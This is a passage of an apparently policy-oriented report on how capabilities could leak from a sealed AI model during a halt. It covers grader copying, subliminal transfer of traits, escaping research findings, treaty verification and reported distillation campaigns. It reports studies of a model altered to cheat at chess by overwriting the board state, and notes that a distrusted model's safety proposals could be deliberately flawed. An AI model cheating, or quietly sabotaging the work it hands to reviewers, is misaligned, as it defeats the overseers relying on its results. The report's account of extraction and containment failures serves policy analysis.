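A capable sealed model could help the trainer get past this problem, so grading may still be unsafe to permit. The model could write easier versions of the task for the student to work up from. It could also give marks out of ten, so that a near miss scores higher than nonsense even when both fail. Two of the four failed methods tried to reward good intermediate steps, but they judged each step by letting the student continue from it, and the student never finished. A strong grader might recognise a good step directly. The trainer could also start by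 training the student on a few worked solutions. CNAS notes that a model trained on good solutions can solve more of the problems during later reinforcement learning.

### Copying the grader

The receiving side may not need the sealed model's grades for long, because it can train a small model to give similar ones. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with five graders in *JUDGESTEALER*, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only what an ordinary user could see.

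They took questions from public collections, gathered three answers to each from a pool of 25 models, and had the grader score each answer from 1 to 10. To save queries, they favoured questions that were unlike earlier ones, that the copy was uncertain about, or that exposed a bias in it, such as a bias towards long answers. They turned the scores into comparisons and rankings without further queries, so an answer that scored 8 counted as better than one that scored 5. This works because the graders' direct comparisons matched their scores about 89% of the time. They then trained the copy on the scores, comparisons and rankings together.

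The table shows how often two of the copies agreed with GPT-5.4 on one of the collections.

| Judgment | Copy with 1.7 billion weights | Copy with 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same score out of ten | 38% | 50% |
| Score within one point | 59% | 73% |
| Same verdict on two answers | 77% | 90% |
| Same order for three answers | 63% | 78% |

Six hundred queries and just over an hour of processing were enough for the smaller copy. Six hundred scores out of ten contain at most about 2,000 bits of information, or 250 bytes.

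These figures measure agreement on everyday requests, and Sun and colleagues didn't train a student with a copied grader. A small model that can rate a cover letter the way GPT-5.4 does probably can't tell whether a long proof is correct. A student trained this way would also tend to exploit any mistakes in the copied grader. The method therefore seems more of a threat to graders of style and general quality than to graders of expert work, although the larger copies did much better.

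### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's outputs can also change a student in ways unrelated to what the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their experiment with several animals. For example, they instructed a teacher to love wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. In the standard set-up, up to 50% of its replies to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 9% before training.

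Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small shift Δ. On any prompt, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. The component of this movement along Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Training on any prompt, whatever its subject, therefore either moves the student along Δ towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction. This isn't guaranteed if the student starts from different weights.

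Students pick up a teacher's preference much more readily when they share its starting model, but a shared start isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number lists. Among those that shared the teacher's exact starting model, 97% ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had, and the median gain over matched controls was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points.

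The developer of a sealed model probably has earlier versions that nearly share its starting point, perhaps copies saved during the same training run or a sibling model already on sale, as Fable 5.2 is to the restricted Mythos 5.2. Tang and colleagues also passed preferences between copies saved at different stages of one pre-training run, and the transfer was strongest when both copies came from late in the run.

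The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million weights. Changing the standing instructions between training and testing also usually removed most of the effect.

A liking for wolves isn't a skill, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that is merely primed to mention the animal. But in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on two narrow skills. For one, they trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed every answer that mentioned counting or spelling.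 A student from the same base model, trained on the remaining answers, improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at letter counting, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. A student from another model family didn't improve.

The second skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, was new to the student. The student learned part of it when trained on the teacher's probabilities, and its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. When trained on the teacher's text alone, it learned only the format of the answers. A keeper who releases only text therefore has some protection against this route. A trainer who wants a particular skill would in any case do better to ask for material about it.

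Dispositions may be the greater worry, especially if governments sealed the model because it behaved badly. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher model so that it cheated at a chess game it couldn't win fairly, for instance by overwriting the board state. Student models trained only on the teacher's number lists, with the teacher's probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

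Grading and cleaning data can also pass on a model's traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write several number lists for each prompt and a grader that preferred cats choose among them. Training on those choices raised the student's preference for cats by about 5 points, and training on the reverse choices lowered it by about 8. The grader was a copy of the same model, and its choices relied on its internal probabilities, so an ordinary written grade may pass on less of the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that biases a student just by selecting from existing preference data.

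### Safety work needs the same products

Much of the material that safety researchers would ask a sealed model for could also train a dangerous model. Hard questions that test for a dangerous skill are also practice problems for it. Marked answers that train a model to refuse harmful requests can train it to comply if someone reverses the marks. A researcher building a deception detector needs examples of deception, which could also train a deceptive model.

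To study whether cheating spreads, Dubiński and colleagues first needed a model that cheated at chess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the severity of the cheating from 0 to 6, and searched for a change to the model that increased both this rating and the number of wins. The altered model won 90.6% of its games. Their purpose was legitimate, but a trainer could use a stronger model's scores in the same way to make a weaker model better at finding software flaws.

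Some safety work could use far less output than training needs. The sealed model could report a student's results on the 10,000 problems as one total, which takes 17 bits, instead of 80,000 separate grades. A single total is almost useless for training. But a user who may submit slightly altered students one after another gets a score for each version and can keep the best. Dubiński and colleagues used scores of this kind in an evolutionary search for a cheating model. Totals also wouldn't be enough for researchers who need to see which answers failed and why, or who want to train a safer model, and these researchers may have the strongest claim to access.

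## Taking research findings out of the sealed model

When a sealed model works out something new, a user can write it down, and other people or models can use it straight away. The finding might be a better training method, faster code, a mathematical proof or a flaw in a cipher. This takes no data collection or training run, both of which are needed to train a student on the model's answers or grades.

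A research finding can also improve more models than other outputs do. If a contractor trains a small model on a sealed model's diagnoses, that one model gets better at medicine, but if the sealed model finds a better training method, every model trained with it improves, on any subject, including models whose developers never had access to the sealed one. Inspectors cannot contain the method again once people understand it.

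Users may come across such findings by accident. Suppose a safety researcher complains that a permitted experiment takes too long, and the sealed model rewrites the training procedure so that it needs half as much computation. The researcher only asked for help with the experiment, but now has a method for training any model with less computation.

### What one finding does to a compute cap

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations, regardless of what they achieve. Suppose a research finding cuts the operations needed to reach some ability from N to N/g. A developer under a cap of C operations can then build what would previously have taken g·C. If the finding halves the compute needed, g is 2, and a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP achieves what previously took 2×10^24. Gains that don't overlap multiply, so with three such findings the same run achieves what previously took 8×10^24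 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues quote two estimates of how large g has been. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. The transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold, which they count as around two years of progress. A halt would slow ordinary progress, because the draft restricts the research behind it. But if a sealed model came up with another idea that saved as much computing as the transformer did, a run at the 10^24 cap could achieve what previously took 7.2×10^24, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 took.

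The draft gives both numbers without error ranges, although they are quite uncertain. They come from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing needed halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The yearly fall could therefore be between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. For a range of rates, the table shows how long it would take before a developer could match DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, within each of the draft's three limits.

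| Limit in the draft | Needs halve every 5 months | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs halve every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 years | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.0 years | 3.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4 years | 5.2 years | 9.6 years |

The bottom row matters most, because runs that small go unreported. Inspectors might have between a little over three years and nearly ten before an unreported run could match DeepSeek-V3. A model worth sealing would probably have taken far more computing to train than DeepSeek-V3. If it had taken 10^27 FLOP, it would be about ten and a half years at the threefold rate before a run of 10^22 FLOP could match it.

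Even the wide interval leaves out some uncertainty. The rates are averages over a period when thousands of researchers had more chips each year to test their ideas on, which would not be true during a halt. Gains on small models sometimes shrink on large ones. Progress also comes in jumps, which worry Scher and colleagues more than the average rate does, because another advance as large as the transformer might come with almost no warning, while a steady threefold fall would be easy to see coming.

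Faster code, by contrast, performs the same number of operations in less time. The draft estimates that sixteen H100 chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, assuming they run at half their top speed. Code that raised this to three quarters would cut the run to about five days. This would not break any limit, but inspectors would have less time to notice a secret run.

### How well models do AI research

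The better a sealed model is at AI research, the more of this it could do. OpenAI measures this ability on its own staff's work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

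These figures measure how much labour the agents save, but not whether an agent can discover anything, because a job of two to four hours is usually a small part of someone else's experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to testing discovery by measuring how well models choose experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting data for pre-training or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acted as the researcher and described an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent (an older Claude model) then wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported the results. The model kept proposing further experiments in this way until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least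 two per task, and compared each model with the best expert attempt.

The measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert reached a score after 40 hours of chip time and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the recent gains are mainly in reaching a good answer quickly.

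The set-up closely resembles a sealed model with a permitted user. The researcher model sent out only short descriptions of experiments, and a different, older model did everything else. By the draft agreement's conversion, 40 hours on one H100 is about a seventieth of 10^22 FLOP, so the receiving side could run such experiments without reporting them. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, and a trick that works on one chip may fail in a large training run.

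Models do worse when their work can't be scored automatically. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published newer results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026).

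In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it counts a good idea as a miss if no human had it in 2026.

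Safety research depends heavily on this sort of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

Current models do best at research with quick feedback and a clear score, such as making training cheaper, and do badly at judging whether a safety proposal is any good. A sealed model with similar strengths would be better at the research the draft is meant to stop than at the safety research that justified keeping it.

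Inside a company, the combined effect already seems large. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic has a large staff and a huge number of chips for experiments. A sealed model's users would presumably have far fewer people and chips during a halt, so the same model would produce less.

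### Findings that left restricted models in 2026

The clearest case so far is an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Mythos Preview, the model the company had declined to release, had found a way to weaken HAWK significantly.

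The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers count strength in bits, and each added bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The model also sped up a known attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, a widely used cipher whose full version has ten rounds. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* notes that neither result affects systems in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

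The public could not query Mythos Preview, but anyone could read what it had found. The same happened in October with a result on the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that solving it takes about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed that about n^1.9992 steps are enough. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

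For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, so it has almost no immediate practical value. A keeper reviewing the result for danger would surely have let it out. The case does show how people can improve a finding after it leaves the model. Two experts now understand the argument more clearly than the model first explained it, and they can teach it to others.

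The companies disclosed less about more dangerous findings. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

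Outsiders can't assess that reassurance. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies named no algorithm. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the agency, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

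The companies still had to reveal some of the finding to give defenders a reason to replace their encryption sooner. They said that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and that the new post-quantum standards don't share them. A rival with a comparable model now knows that the flaws exist, roughly where to look, and that a model can find them. That is much less than a working attack, but it could save the rival a lot of fruitless searching.

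### What the draft agreement would restrict

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions cover training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computing it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A research division of the agreement's technical body would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled research. Countries would have to stop people funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

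A broader version of *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website drops the words "significantly" and "dramatically". It covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes them more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The broader wording is safer for a sealed model because small gains add up. Fourteen savings of 5% each would halve the computing needed, though none is dramatic on its own. However, the broader wording could also turn ordinary engineering help, such as speeding up a slow program, into restricted research.

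Verification under Article IX relies mostly on watching people. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. Inspectors could place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, interview people who used to do restricted research, and track where they work. In the website version of Article IX, inspectors would also track these people's whereabouts.

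Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. But a sealed model can do the work of a skilled researcher for a user outside these groups, who may not understand the significance of the result.

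A sealed model would in one respect be easier to supervise than a person, because it does its research on guarded machines and an auditor could read every word it writes, which no one can do with a scientist's thoughts. Supervision becomes difficult once a user leaves with a research idea from the model. Article IX asks for secure channels to report and contain accidental discoveries, and this may be the provision that fits a sealed model best. But it works only if the user recognises the discovery and chooses to report it.

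In training runs large enough to need approval, inspectors would also check that developers use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of restricted research. These checks should catch a leaked method in a declared run. They would not cover smaller runs, where a method that saves computing is most useful to a developer trying to avoid detection.

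### Precedents for keeping research secret

Scher and colleagues draw on the example of nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing or making atomic weapons is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government releases it, even if a private citizen thought of it. The same rule applied to a sealed model would make every new training method secret until a reviewer cleared it.

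The legal basis for the born-secret rule is uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot after a newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

Someone who obtains a bomb design also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to make without anyone noticing. A better AI training method still requires chips, but it reduces how many are needed. Limiting the spread of AI capabilities would therefore depend more on secrecy than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons did.

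Cryptography is a closer match, because the dangerous thing there was also mathematics. Until 1996, American export rules classed many cryptographic techniques as defence articles, and under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 the government has put secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography-related patents. The record of such secrecy is discouraging, since British government cryptographers worked out public-key encryption in secret in the early 1970s and American academics discovered it independently within a few years. If several companies have models of similar strength, independent rediscovery could take months rather than years.

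At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and ruled out some of the riskiest, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. These guidelines restricted the experiments themselves, so there was no dangerous result to keep secret. For a sealed model, that would mean refusing certain questions rather than censoring the answers. This would be more reliable than censoring if users could tell in advance which questions lead to a better training method.

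### Releasing findings and reviewing them first

Safety results are the main reason to keep a sealed model running, but they are worth little if they aren't shared. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt under conditions that include alignment researchers having spent years successfully solving problems and an established consensus that their methods work. Researchers need to be able to read the results to reach that consensus.

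Outside checks matter more when the author is a model that governments sealed because they didn't trust it. Its safety proposals could be wrong, or even deliberately flawed, and a small cleared team might miss the flaw. Some findings are easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES speed-up was much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what it is supposed to mean. A claim that some training method makes models honest has no key to recover or theorem to check, so it needs many sceptical readers.

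Secrecy has already hindered such checking. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, and a treaty body would give the same one during a halt. But the public has to take METR's word for a very important conclusion because it can't examine most of the grounds for it.

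Releasing findings also protects people. Had Anthropic kept the HAWK attack to itself, a broken scheme might have become a standard. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is now choosing new ones. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited another cryptographer, Shafi Goldwasser, whose view is that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

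One reason to review findings before releasing them is that publication is irreversible. A reviewer can release a harmless finding later, but can't take back a dangerous one. Labeling a finding as safety research doesn't establish that it is harmless. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to train a model, came largely out of safety research, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

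Researchers still argue about this over individual papers. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a critic objected that a test of judgment about safety research is almost the same as a test of general research judgment, and that Anthropic could then train its models to pass it. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it's unclear how well progress on one hard-to-verify kind of research carries over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger already if it carried over easily. Neither could point to a decisive experiment, and reviewers of a sealed model's findings would face the same question every week.

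Partial release would help in some cases. A reviewer could publish a finding's conclusion and give the method only to independent checkers with clearance. METR's arrangement has a useful rule that evaluators may always disclose that something is missing and whether their conclusions depend on it. For a cipher flaw, the reviewer could withhold the details until people have replaced the cipher, when there is little left to protect.

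A training method never becomes safe in this way, because it stays useful for as long as anyone trains models. To find out whether a safety method also raises capability, reviewers would have to train models with and without it and compare them. If the method does raise capability, they will have done restricted research. A test on small models would be less risky but might miss an effect that appears only in large ones. Reviewers also can't easily avoid the problem by approving safety work and holding back training methods, because many of the most promising ways to make a model safer are changes to how people train it.

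## What happened when rivals harvested commercial models' outputs

The best field evidence on capability leakage comes from companies that sell access to their models. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that outsiders had collected their models' answers in bulk, apparently to train competing models. The US government then accused six Chinese companies of doing this since at least late 2024. Nearly all the numbers come from the accusers, and nobody else has had a way to check them.

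### The reported campaigns

In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace the ones Anthropic closes.

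Anthropic could count the exchanges, but it had to infer who was behind them and why. To identify the actors, it used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic inferred the purpose mainly from the requests, which were repetitive and concentrated on skills worth training a model in, such as coding and using software tools.

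Anthropic saw MiniMax's campaign most clearly because it noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the move doesn't prove copying by itself, but the campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans.

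Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a later, larger case. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

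The two disclosures together cover more than 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. SCSP cautions that these are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world but did not name them. In a more technical report, Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts. It inferred from the breadth of the questions that the aim was to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the models' hidden reasoning.

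OpenAI had a similar problem in July with users who had found a way to make its models reveal reasoning that the company hides. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI noticed a low level of suspicious activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts of the same kind from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but it wasn't sure that all of the activity was connected.

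In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, made the widest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named earlier. They accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

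All these counts could be too low or too high. They leave out campaigns that nobody noticed, but they may also include unrelated requests, because the resellers mixed the harvesting with other customers' traffic and Anthropic hasn't explained how it separated the two.

### How much text the companies may have collected

Anthropic and Google can measure how many tokens they serve, but they published only counts of exchanges or prompts. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, roughly converted exchanges to tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Anthropic's February cases. The table applies his assumption to each campaign and also shows the result at 1,000 tokens per exchange, since plain chat answers are often shorter than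 that.

| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Billions of tokens at 1,000 each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 29 | 288 | 720 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Unnamed, against Google | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Lambert's range seems reasonable for long programming sessions, in which the model reads files, runs tools and writes a lot of code. It's probably too high for DeepSeek's traffic, which included requests for Claude to grade answers.

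If the range is right, the larger campaigns collected a lot of material for post-training. The Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 model on a set of about 20 billion tokens. Lambert says that set could be built this way, and he thinks one ten times as large would be very reasonable. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used the low end of his range to estimate that MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens, and agreed that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected fewer tokens than Olmo 3's set contains.

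CNAS draws a stronger conclusion from the same estimate, arguing that even divided among the three companies, the harvested outputs exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used in training R1. An equal split would be only 8 to 21 times that amount, and the actual split was far from equal. DeepSeek's share comes to less than 4 billion tokens even at the top of Lambert's range, and Lambert expected so small a sample to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

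### Disputes over who did it

The most public argument was about Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model in developing K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He didn't publish the information.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his joke that this would be a Guinness World Record. The window may have been somewhat longer, because Fable 5 was already running in June when the government ordered Anthropic to shut it down. Even so, Xian's timeline is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built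 K3 from Fable's answers.

The timing argument is weaker against the claim that K3 was trained on some Fable 5 data late in its development. A company can add new examples late in post-training, and the *s1* researchers needed only 26 minutes to train on their thousand. The agencies repeated the accusation in September and called the amount of Fable 5 data "significant". Lambert disagrees. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he judged from the timeline that Fable 5, as a teacher model, had probably had no impact on K3. OpenAI's July case doesn't settle the matter, because the activity peaked more than a week after K3 came out.

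The dates in the agencies' advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models whose outputs they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the twelve existed. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's updates to both models later in 2025, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't launch until the end of September, after the alleged period. These errors make the accusation harder to take on trust, though they don't show that it is false. The agencies also don't explain in the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot how they know what they allege.

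China's government rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for an end to "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

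The commerce ministry responded differently. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless but also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models, and it now promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Calling the practice normal does little to deny that it happened, and neither ministry's reply addressed the counts. Chen and Li's complaint that the advisory offered no evidence is stronger.

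OpenAI was no more forthcoming. Johnson notes that its report cites no technical basis for blaming Moonshot, and the company told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it relied on. Withholding the details may be sensible, since publishing them would show the next group what to avoid, but it leaves everyone else to choose which party to believe.

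Some evidence comes from the Chinese models themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. Lambert thinks models do this because they have trained on text in which Claude or ChatGPT describes itself. But such text is also common online, so these answers don't show whether a company harvested it on purpose, or how much. Epoch AI mentions a related method that compares the words and phrases models tend to use. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give the method, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

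### Whether harvesting was central to the companies' progress

The agencies claim that harvesting is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows how badly the companies wanted the data, but not how much their models gained from it.

CNAS makes a better argument that harvesting works. It says these companies are capable and face fierce competition, so harvesting would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help them. CNAS adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to break free from their "reliance on shortcuts", and that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is underdeveloped, which suggests the companies get such data elsewhere.

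The companies probably gained something, but their spending shows only that the data was worth more than its price, and model answers are cheap. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), whose own company Zyphra also distils from other models, suspects that Chinese developers prefer models to human experts because models are vastly cheaper and nearly as good. He thinks China could quickly build a data industry if it needed one. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation as a shortcut would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for the independent companies than for the big technology groups.

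Beren and Lambert both doubt that most of a modern model's ability comes from harvested answers. According to Beren, developers mostly use them to start post-training, and the largest gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning needs the student model's own attempts, so the developer must generate most of the text on its own chips. He thinks harvesting helps most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good solutions. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and he expects the effect of harvesting to keep shrinking. The companies' published recipes are consistent with this view. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its own expert model for each field and then distilled these experts into DeepSeek-V4. However,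 a company that had broken another's terms of service would be unlikely to say so in its recipe.

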